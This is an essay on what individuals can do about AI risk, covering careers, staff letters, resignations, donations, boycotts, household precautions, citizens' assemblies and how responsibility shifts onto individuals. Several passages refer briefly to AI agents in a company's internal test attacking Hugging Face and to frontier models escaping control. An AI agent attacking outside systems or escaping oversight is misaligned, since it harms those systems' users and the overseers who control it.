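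The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists free or funded programmes that take people from outside universities and AI companies. Most don't require a PhD or published research. Some, such as a fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy, require other kinds of experience. Application windows are short, and applications for many of this winter's programmes had closed by October.

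That timetable is hard to fit within Rodriguez's deadline. A software engineer who applies in February for a programme that runs from June to August, then spends three months looking for a job, would start work in December 2027, when the decisive year is nearly over. If Rodriguez is right about the timing, her appeal applies mostly to people who could be useful within weeks, such as a security specialist or a congressional aide. Anyone who needs retraining is betting that there is more time, which Rodriguez accepts is possible.

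Eligible applicants may still have a poor chance of getting in. Suppose ten programmes each accept 5% of applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, an average person who applied to all ten would have about a 40% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95^10). But selectors look for similar things, so a few people will get several offers and most will get none. It makes sense to try a short course or a small project before resigning from a job.

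New funding is creating more positions in AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the funder Coefficient Giving is offering up to $2 million to develop an idea for a technical safety organisation and up to $20 million to build one. A new institute for mathematicians aims to hire 10 to 30 of them by January. Interest in the field has also grown, so it isn't clear whether getting a position has become easier.

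Competition also affects how much good a new recruit does. If an equally good runner-up would have filled the post, she adds little by taking it, beyond freeing the runner-up to work elsewhere. She adds much more if the post would have stayed empty, which is more likely for jobs that need rare skills than for popular entry-level jobs.

Whether people can work in AI safety also depends on where they live. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* says that AI safety can be a well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London, but is "more of a hobby" in China. Chinese charities need government approval and supervision, and independent safety groups there have almost no money. A talented graduate in Beijing who is worried about AI may therefore have no safety job to move into.

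### Speaking out from inside an AI company

People who already work at AI companies can act without changing careers. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the means to slow development to exist before anyone needed them. *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* (Shivam) says that the letter isn't a call for a pause. This is more accurate than *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), which presents the letter as a request to slow AI down.

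Signing the letter was a fairly safe way to speak out, because Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. The letter later had about 1,386 signatures. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

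Jacob Coxon took a much bigger personal risk by resigning from Anthropic on September 9. AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. He had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he had signed the July letter, according to Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that preventing a race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

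Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Coxon gave up company shares two months before they would have become his. Some people dismiss such warnings as marketing, but this is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He could still be wrong about the danger.

Coxon's post received 153 million views in 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days, Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed.

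Politicians noticed too. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, arranged a meeting with one representative and about six turned up. The pollster David Shor found that AI's salience rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

Coxon probably affected when all this happened more than he changed anyone's position. Altman had already suggested in July that companies might have to slow down, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their proposed ban six days before the resignation. People were also readier to believe Coxon after the Hugging Face attack. No law followed in the autumn, partly because members of the House of Representatives had gone home to campaign.

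The risks to employees became clearer in early October, when OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job.

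The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give a more specific reason for the firings, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the firings were justified, colleagues who don't know what they could be fired for may stop talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI had promised only weeks earlier to give those evaluators more access.

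Contracts can also discourage people from speaking. Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain found a clause that bars them from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google has told staff that it won't enforce the clause against people who leave, and has removed the lifelong part for new employees, but it hasn't changed existing contracts. British law overrides such clauses for certain disclosures in the public interest, such as reports of crimes or dangers to health. Employees can't easily tell whether a warning about a future AI model would qualify, so they would do well to see a lawyer before posting anything.

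In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure from staff works because companies fear losing talented people and because many people inside them want to do the right thing. Employees can also notice when a company's private conduct doesn't match its public position. Wiblin's example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic quietly circulated, which would have overridden most of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Circulating it weakens the credit Anthropic deserves for Amodei's public opposition to a broad federal law of this kind.

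Resigning may not be the best choice for every worried employee. After many others have resigned, another resignation is unlikely to draw 153 million views. The effect also depends on the person's job. A company slows down a little when it loses someone who makes models more capable, but if it loses a safety researcher, it may miss the next problem. Some staff are trying to organise without quitting. One group has formed a cross-company coalition to hold chief executives to their promises, and another organiser wants to start a labour union focused on safety.

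### What a donation can buy

People who can't do this work themselves can donate to organisations that do it. A gift might fund an experiment, an evaluator's salary or a campaign for a new law. It reduces risk only if it lets the organisation do something it couldn't otherwise afford, and that work then changes what a company or government does.

Suppose a group spends $1 million a year and has one chance in 1,000 of securing a law that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. If a $1,000 gift buys a thousandth of that effect, it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, the gift saves 80 lives on average, at $12.50 each. But if the money, the campaign and the law each achieve only a tenth as much as the donor guessed, it saves 0.08 lives, at $12,500 each. The best global health charities, such as those that distribute mosquito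 nets, can save a life for a few thousand dollars, so the gift could do far more good than a donation to them, or less.

Experience doesn't narrow these guesses much. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) gives an example from shipping policy, where the benefits are much easier to measure. By its own standards, Coefficient Giving would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing an American shipping law ten years early. A campaign that raises the chance of repeal by one percentage point will still fail almost every time, so the funder can't easily distinguish it from one that has no effect.

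For small donors, the most relevant guide is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a survey of groups that organise the public. Vael Gates argues that these groups have received far less money than the rest of AI safety and could use more within weeks. However, the groups wrote most of their own entries, nobody independently verified their claims, and Gates also founded a grassroots organisation. Donors can therefore use the survey to see which groups are asking for money and why, but not to tell which group achieves the most per dollar.

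According to Astral Codex Ten, billionaires already fund most of the obvious causes, but candidates and some partisan organisations can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. However, Leicht warns in *The Flood* that a surge of donations from newly rich AI company staff could provoke opponents if it all goes through the few advocacy groups already in Washington. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that safety groups had become a major source of election funding by October.

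Small donors can also help AI safety groups stay independent of AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that organisations hoping for some of this money hesitate to criticise the company. The newsletter also calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the sole funder of AI safety. That seems exaggerated, since *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) names several other large funders. But Chen suspects that those funders' wealth also depends heavily on AI, so a crash in the companies' value could hurt many safety groups at once. A thousand people who keep giving $20 a month would provide $240,000 a year that doesn't depend on any AI company's share price.

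Donors who care more about local harms can instead fund groups that oppose data centres. Common Dreams' *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement* counts 833 such groups active in 49 American states. It says opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. The writer's organisation funds such groups, so it has an interest in the cause. Donors can see whether a project was stopped, but stopping one mostly protects people who live near the site.

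Even professionals rely on rough judgements. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, admits that a recommender for a large fund didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising application. The post advises donors to match their effort to the size of the gift, so that someone giving $50 doesn't spend a week on research. Someone giving $5,000 could reasonably ask a group what it would do with the extra money and which activities it has dropped because they didn't work.

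### Using less AI, or switching

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limit how much AI they use. Young adults were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.

The most common reason people gave for limiting their use of AI was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already do (22%). A company could win many of them back by handling their data better, without making its models any safer, so their choice isn't quite a protest against AI. Limiting use is still a sensible way to keep personal information private, and it may help people keep skills they would otherwise lose by relying on a chatbot.

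But 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. Someone who deletes every chatbot may still apply for a job at a company that screens applicants with AI, or receive a letter that her doctor's software drafted. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, argues that people need real ways to choose when AI is used and to opt out where it matters, but individuals can't create those options by themselves.

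Many chatbots let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. Opting out takes a minute and limits how the company uses future conversations, but it generally can't remove what a trained model has already learned. It also does almost nothing to slow AI development. If a million of a billion users opted out, the company would lose about 0.1% of its conversations, and it has other sources of data. An employer or school can do more by negotiating a contract that protects everyone who uses the system.

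A boycott has to hurt a company to change what it does. If 100,000 people cancel $20-a-month subscriptions, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue loses $24 million a year, or 0.12%. Free users may even save the company money by leaving. If everyone who leaves switches to a competitor, the AI industry as a whole loses nothing.

Switching could still help if customers moved to a company with better safeguards and rivals noticed why. That is hard to arrange when experts disagree about which company is safest. The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 urged people to cancel ChatGPT, but pledges to join such a campaign don't show how many people had been paying, or how many came back a month later. A boycott would be easier for a company to respond to, and easier to judge, if it made one clear demand, such as letting outside evaluators publish their findings. Large customers matter most because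 one firm with 10,000 paid accounts has as much buying power as 10,000 separate households, and its purchasing manager can ask for test results before signing.

### Precautions and conversations at home

Families have the most control over ordinary harms, such as scams. They can protect themselves against voice-cloning scams by calling the relative back on a known number, and the same check works for a suspicious text or video.

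Children's use of chatbots is harder to manage because the danger may build up over months of private conversation. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. These are allegations, but a parent can set limits without waiting for a verdict. She could allow homework help while keeping chatbots out of bedrooms at night, and ask from time to time what her child talks to them about. Parental controls can help, though a child can get around them with another account or a friend's phone. Strict rules may also lead a child to hide a worrying conversation, so it is worth keeping the rules few and easy to discuss. It is uncertain how much such limits reduce harm.

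None of this does much against loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a company's internal test, so no parental setting or cancelled subscription would have stopped them. A household also can't separate itself from the banks, hospitals and power grids that an uncontrolled system might damage. Some cash, stored water and a printed list of phone numbers would help in a short outage, whatever caused it, but would be little use if people permanently lost control of AI.

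Talking to friends and relatives could matter more, because it can lead someone else to act. 80,000 Hours argues that people learn from those they trust which views are reasonable, and suggests describing how your thinking has changed. It also recommends looking for people who are already getting worried and telling them how they can help.

In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes Firebell, an organisation whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency, then "make noise" by talking to their families at Thanksgiving, writing to friends or ringing bells every evening. The main goal is to recruit more members. If each member recruits 0.5 new members on average, one person eventually leads to a group of two, including herself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). At 0.9 the group reaches ten, and above one it keeps growing until it runs out of willing people. Small improvements in recruitment can therefore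 matter a lot, but only if some members eventually do something besides recruiting.

There is decent evidence that behaviour spreads within households, though not about AI. In two American experiments, David Nickerson (2008) had canvassers encourage whoever answered the door to vote. About 60% of the effect passed to the other voter in the home. Telling a relative to worry about AI doesn't give them a specific task like voting, which is familiar and has a fixed date. A conversation about AI is therefore more likely to help if it ends with a specific action, such as checking a child's chatbot settings or reading about a job opening.

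### Comparing the options

The ratings below combine the evidence with judgement about how directly each action could work.

| Action | Cost | Who can do it | Whose risk, and which | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career change | Months of effort, perhaps lower pay | People with useful skills and some savings | Everyone's; potentially all AI risks | Plausible, but hard to measure for one person |
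| Signing a staff letter | Low if managers support it | AI company employees | Everyone's; mainly loss of control | It shows concern; its effect on policy is unclear |
| Resigning publicly | Income, shares, perhaps legal trouble | A few AI company employees | Everyone's; mainly loss of control | Coxon drew huge attention; effects on policy are uncertain |
| Donation | Any amount | Anyone with money to spare | Everyone's or local people's, depending on the group | Weak; estimates vary enormously |
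| Limiting use or opting out | Minutes, some convenience | Most users, but only for AI they choose to use | Their own; privacy and reliance on AI | Good reasons to expect some privacy benefit; little effect on frontier AI |
| Boycott | Loss of a useful product | Mostly paying customers | Everyone's; depends on the demand | Weak |
| Calling back, or a code word | Almost nothing | Nearly everyone | Their own and their family's; impersonation scams | Sound reasoning, but no measured fall in losses |
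| Limits on children's chatbots | Time and some arguments | Parents and carers | Their children's; harmful conversations and overuse | Uncertain |
| Talking to friends and family | An awkward hour | Nearly everyone | Potentially everyone's; depends on what listeners do | Good for voting, untested for AI |

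## When do lay people get a say in decisions about AI?

Campaigns usually decide what they want before they ask anyone for help. A person who copies ControlAI's letter adds support for a ban on superintelligence, but has no say in how long the ban would last or whether a ban is the right policy. Someone who helps form a position hears the options and arguments first, and can reach a conclusion that the organisers dislike. Governments and AI companies have occasionally given people this chance, with very uneven results.

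### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US housing department, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks ways of involving people by how much power they get over the result. On the bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings only to win people's support. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can listen and speak but can't make anyone act on what they say, which Arnstein called tokenism. People gain real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

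A council that sends residents a leaflet about a planned data centre is informing them. If it invites comments and then makes the decision itself, it is consulting them. It shares power with them if it can't approve the data centre without their agreement, as in the American communities that voted on data centres in November 2026.

Governments tend to use a less demanding scale of public participation. The OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence* has only three levels: information, consultation and engagement. Even at the engagement level, officials can keep the whole decision for themselves.

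Arnstein's ladder measures how much power participants have, not how well they understand the issue. Voters in a referendum have a lot of power but may have read nothing about the question, while members of a citizens' assembly may study it for days and a minister may still ignore their conclusions.

| | Public consultation | Public dialogue | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The government | Whoever pays for it, often a ministry | The organiser sets the topic; members may choose the issues within it |
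| Who takes part | Anyone who responds | A few dozen people recruited to reflect the population | People drawn by lot, with adjustments for age, sex and so on |
| What evidence they get | Mostly the government's own document | Presentations, then group discussion | Several days of speakers, questions and discussion |
| What happens to the result | Officials summarise it and ministers decide | Researchers write a report for officials | Members vote on recommendations, which usually only advise |

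### A consultation that changed a policy

In December 2024 the British government asked for views on four options for AI and copyright, and said it preferred letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026) reports that the government received 11,520 responses, mostly reflecting the views of rights holders and the creative industries. Only 3% backed the opt-out plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026), while 88% wanted copyright strengthened so that developers would need a licence in every case.

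In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option without choosing another, which left copyright law unchanged. It gave the consultation responses as one reason, along with gaps in the evidence and developments in AI and in other countries, so the consultation helped to change the decision. Parliament had also put pressure on the government by making it publish an economic assessment of all four options.

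It is less clear that lay people played much part in it. Suppose a country has 200,000 creative workers among 40 million adults. If 5% of the creative workers and one in 20,000 of the other adults respond to a consultation, about five out of six responses come from creative workers. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* notes that the government made a similar point about its own figures. A consultation is a good way to find objections from people who know a subject well, but it measures public opinion poorly.

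English courts can overturn a decision if the government consulted people after making up its mind. Ministers may still say which option they prefer, but they later admitted that doing so in the copyright consultation had been a mistake, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

### Forty-five adults and a thousand pupils

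The research company Ipsos ran a public dialogue for Britain's science and technology ministry on the AI skills people will need over the next ten years. In it, 45 people spent about 13.5 hours hearing presentations and discussing AI in areas such as health care, education and travel (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026). They thought that whoever uses AI to make something should label it, so that the public doesn't have to work out what is AI-made. *AI Skills for Life and Work*, the report on the dialogue, states that its findings are not government policy, and nobody has shown that they changed a decision.

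Answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Participants found AI tools easy to use, but in a related survey only 21% of the public felt confident using AI in daily life. Seaman and colleagues think participants took "skills" to mean getting the output they wanted, while the survey also covered topics such as privacy and risk.

There is a stronger case that a 2025 exercise for the Department for Education influenced policy. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, wrote a toolkit for teachers to run the discussions in their own classrooms, and more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. In January 2026 the department added sections to its safety standards for AI products in schools, covering cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Under one new standard, products should not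 give full answers by default, which is close to the "schools mode" that pupils had suggested.

Tim Davies of Connected by Data wrote at the time that many of the changes "reflect" the pupils' discussions (Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*). By May, Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) made the stronger claim that the dialogues "led to" changes in the standards. The evidence fits the earlier wording better. Slides in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026) list the dialogues beside expert interviews and a literature review. The official note on the update, preserved by govdiff (2026), mentions changes to the Online Safety Act and emerging risks but not pupils. The pupils probably helped, but the department could have reached the same standards without them. It could have shown what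 difference they made by publishing each suggestion with its reply.

### Forty people drawn by lot

The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and published an unusually full account of it, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days. Among these volunteers, 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of everyone who answered. The organisers therefore used a weighted lottery, which gave people from under-represented groups a better chance, and graduates ended up with 37.5% of the 40 places. But the lottery couldn't correct for the fact that over 97% of the people who got a letter hadn't volunteered.

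On the first weekend, a professor from the centre explained how AI works, two national politicians discussed regulation, and members questioned the speakers. Members then sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they cut these to five issues, drafted proposals, edited the wording together on a large screen and voted on the final version. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to check that AI meets ethical standards.

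The organisers chose the speakers, although the members chose the issues. One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research at places such as EPFL, and an EPFL professor had done much of the teaching. This doesn't prove that anyone steered the members. In the questionnaire, 57% of people already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, and members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Still, a host that didn't stand to benefit from the proposals would have been better.

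Although the assembly was carefully organised, it counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because no authority had promised to answer its proposals. The organisers planned to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates, but nobody has shown that they changed a decision.

### What developers have asked the public

Anthropic's 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI is the best-known attempt by an AI company to give the public a say. Anthropic wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the principles used to train its models. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

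They used Polis, a website that sorts people into groups who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support. If 90% of one group and 30% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36, even though the average support is the same when the groups are equal in size. This stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but it also tends to drop the questions on which people disagree most, which may be the important ones.

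Anthropic's researchers merged the most widely supported statements into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. A model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias in tests. The public model remained an experiment, but in March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer document that its staff wrote, with comments from outside experts.

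OpenAI reported a similar exercise in August 2025. It had asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge possible chatbot answers, and had changed some of its rules for models where people disagreed with them. In both exercises, the companies asked people how a chatbot should behave, but did not let them decide whether to train the next model or who should be able to stop it.

Outsiders can also organise this kind of exercise. In 2025 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, held 36 workshops in which 281 people assessed two AI tools for public services. Participants learned how a tool worked, discussed its benefits and risks, and said whether public bodies should use it and on what conditions. The developers of both tools accepted every recommendation.

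Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) gives reason for caution about how much influence lay people have. For the report, 144 people assessed Consult, a tool that sorts responses to government consultations. They wanted the developer, a government team, to consider alternatives to OpenAI's model. The team replied that it was already testing some, and that the exercise confirmed many of the decisions it had been making. It also accepted the other recommendations, such as helping officials keep clear records, but the report includes only the team's promise to act on them, so we can't tell from it whether the tool changed.

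### Should an assembly's decisions be binding?

Pull the Plug's coalition asked the UK government to back binding citizens' assemblies on AI "and implement their decisions", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). At another London march, on December 5, 2026, a spokesperson called for "people-led regulation" instead of rules shaped by technology companies (News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

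Transformer points out that climate and economic campaigners have often made such demands with little success. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a petition for an assembly, all of whose proposals the government would have had to enact. The petition closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures.

The best argument for binding assemblies is that governments can reject or weaken the proposals of non-binding ones. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly unfiltered, but he then rejected or weakened many of them. The Swiss members received no such promise.

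But making an assembly's decisions binding would give its members a lot of power, even though voters can't remove them and chance affects who they are. If a country were evenly split on a question, a random group of 40 would have at least 24 members (60%) on one side about 27% of the time. With 150 members, a majority of 60% or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so an assembly with legal force should be much larger than the Swiss one. A British assembly also couldn't control how an American company trains its models, though it could set conditions for selling them in Britain.

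Ireland found a good compromise on abortion. A citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution, and in 2018 voters approved the change in a referendum by about two to one. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Few AI rules would justify a referendum, but a law could require parliament to vote publicly on an assembly's proposals by a fixed date, while leaving it free to reject them.

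### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Some campaigners also want the public to have a say in global AI governance. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that a second is due in New York in May 2027. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a proposal to connect these meetings to discussions among ordinary people around the world.

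Community groups would hold local assemblies on questions identified by the UN meeting. Their conclusions would reach the meeting through "docking points", such as a chance to influence the agenda beforehand and a slot in the main programme. Afterwards, organisers would track what happened to the public's input and tell the participants. There could also be a transnational assembly. The model comes partly from climate summits, and a recent global assembly linked to the COP30 summit gave 100 people more than 40 hours of learning.

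If the seats in a global group of 100 were allocated by population, there would be one for every 82 million people, so most countries would have none. Local assemblies could include many more people, but whoever combined their conclusions would have a lot of influence over the result.

The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a collection of over 80 exercises on AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants. The organisers hoped for hundreds of community assemblies before the next meeting, but at the end of July their next steps had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026).

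Even a well-funded citizens' track would have limited power, because the Global Dialogue doesn't make binding rules. The track would let people contribute to a discussion among governments, which could matter if those governments later negotiated a treaty.

### Do ordinary people know enough?

Many people have mistaken beliefs about vaccines or nuclear power, which is a reason to doubt their judgement on frontier AI. Supporters of citizens' assemblies reply that members, like jurors, hear evidence before they decide. In 2023 the People's Panel on AI followed Britain's AI Safety Summit for four days, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. Davies, of Connected by Data, which organised the panel, says the recommendations added depth to the summit's discussions, but an independent judgement would be more convincing.

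Members of the Swiss assembly wanted a label for work made by humans, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature. A signature can show who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but it can't show that a human made the work, because a person could sign a picture that AI had made. An engineer could have explained this to the members in a few minutes, which suggests that assemblies should have specialists test their proposals before the final vote.

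Other questions don't have a technical answer. Knowing how neural networks work isn't enough to decide how long a delay to new medicines is worth accepting for a lower risk of catastrophe. Lay people also sometimes know more than specialists. Pupils know how they really use chatbots for homework, and people who receive social care told Nesta they wanted to help check AI summaries of their own meetings for mistakes.

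Hardly anyone has experience of a frontier model escaping control, so a citizens' assembly on superintelligence would depend heavily on its speakers. Its members would need to hear from and question both someone who wants a ban and someone who thinks the danger is negligible.

I find speed a more serious problem than competence. The Swiss report came out about three months after the last session, and the Ipsos report ten months after the research ended. That is much too slow for deciding whether a company should release a model next week. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent British assembly, which could at least start work without months of preparation. Even so, assemblies are better suited to decisions that can take longer, such as how much risk a regulator should allow.

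### Asking people after the decision

Participation can also make a decision look fairer without changing it. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* covers Magic Notes, a tool that writes up social workers' meetings. Most participants liked it, but some asked why nobody had consulted the public before more than 100 councils began trying it. If participants had rejected the tool, those councils would have had to stop trials they had already started.

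Taking part can raise people's trust before anyone has kept a promise. The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% before the Consult workshops to 45% by the end. They may simply have learned reassuring facts, but a developer could hold the same workshops to gain trust with no intention of changing its product. Supporters sometimes encourage treating participation as a way to gain trust, as when Davies warns officials that AI efforts without it "risk public backlash".

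People outside these exercises are more sceptical. According to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, fewer than one in three people across the countries it surveyed expect their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

The objection is strong against badly timed exercises, but it doesn't justify giving up on public participation. The British government dropped its preferred copyright policy after thousands of people objected. If the public stays away, ministers will still hear from AI companies. O'Keeffe (2025) finds in *Making good* that public input has already "taken a back seat" in the language of British AI policy.

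An organiser who wants to avoid tokenism can tell participants before the first session who will make the decision, which parts are still open, and when they will get a reply. The decision-maker also has to be prepared to accept "Don't use this tool" as an answer.

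## How does responsibility for AI risk get moved onto individuals?

People who use AI are often advised to check a chatbot's answers, watch what their children tell it, and learn new skills before AI takes their jobs. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) objects that this moves responsibility away from the companies and governments that could make AI safer.

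The argument that responsibility for AI risk gets moved onto individuals has four steps, and each needs its own evidence. First, a harm has structural causes. Second, public discussion presents it as a matter of individual conduct. Third, those who could change the structure gain from this. Fourth, structural change therefore comes later than it otherwise would.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
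|---|---|---|
| The causes are structural | The harm changes when rules or products change, while people stay much the same | The harm is very common |
| Discussion puts it down to individuals | A fair sample of ads, news or policy documents | One memorable slogan |
| Those who could change the structure gain | Costs or laws avoided, plus internal documents if the claim is that they planned it | A company paid for the campaign |
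| Structural change comes later | A comparison with similar places where people heard less of the message | A law took a long time to pass |

A company can gain from a campaign it sincerely believes in, so the third step doesn't require a conspiracy. Even a company with a selfish motive can give good advice.

### The i-frame and the s-frame

The best-known version of the argument comes from *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), by the psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein. The paper distinguishes two ways of looking at a social problem. In the i-frame (i for individual), the problem is how people behave, and the remedy is to help them choose better. In the s-frame (s for system), the problem is the rules, norms and institutions people live under, and the remedy is to change those.

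A poster that asks people to put bottles in the bin belongs to the i-frame, while a law that adds a ten-cent deposit to every bottle belongs to the s-frame. The deposit means that dropping a bottle costs ten cents and picking one up earns ten cents, so there will be less litter even if nobody becomes more considerate.

Chater and Loewenstein compare countries and periods to show that a problem is structural. Australians, for example, used to save less for retirement than Americans. Australia then made contributions compulsory and banned nearly all early withdrawals, and it is now among the countries best prepared for retirement. The new rules probably explain this change better than an increase in Australians' patience.

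In *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, Loewenstein tells Bittel that both men once advised the British government's "Nudge Unit". A nudge steers people towards a better choice without forbidding the others. They now think this work unwittingly helped companies that opposed regulation, and that nudges mostly do little. In 126 trials by two American nudge units, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Even a nudge that changes people's choices may not change the overall outcome. When Swiss electricity customers got a green tariff by default, over 85% of households kept it, but this mostly gave them green power that other customers would have used.

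Individual and structural measures can also work together. Americans smoke far less than they did in the mid-1900s, after a long campaign that included warning labels as well as taxes and smoking bans. Chater and Loewenstein also warn in *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from their 2026 book, that changes to a system can go horribly wrong. A critic of advice to individuals therefore has to show that it replaced a structural measure that would have worked.

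### Litter

In 1953 Vermont banned the sale of beer in non-refillable bottles. The same year, businessmen from the drinks and packaging industries founded Keep America Beautiful to campaign against litter, according to the Container Recycling Institute's *Keeping America Befuddled* (2006). Talking Points Memo's *Inside Plastic Executives’ Late-20th-Century Campaign to Blame Consumers for Their Industry’s Waste* reports that viewers thought the group was an impartial civic organisation.

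Keep America Beautiful's *Key Milestones in Our History* dates its most famous television ad to 1971. An actor dressed as a Native American paddles through floating rubbish, watches a driver throw a bag out of a car, and sheds a tear. The ad ends with the words "People start pollution. People can stop it." The group's sponsors included the container makers American Can and Owens-Illinois.

The companies had a well-documented interest, since they were fighting deposit laws at the time. EBSCO's *Keep America Beautiful Is Founded* reports that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society left the group's advisory board after some of its leaders opposed such laws. SourceWatch's *Keep America Beautiful*, a hostile account, quotes critics who say the group refuses to accept that deposit laws are a workable way to reduce litter.

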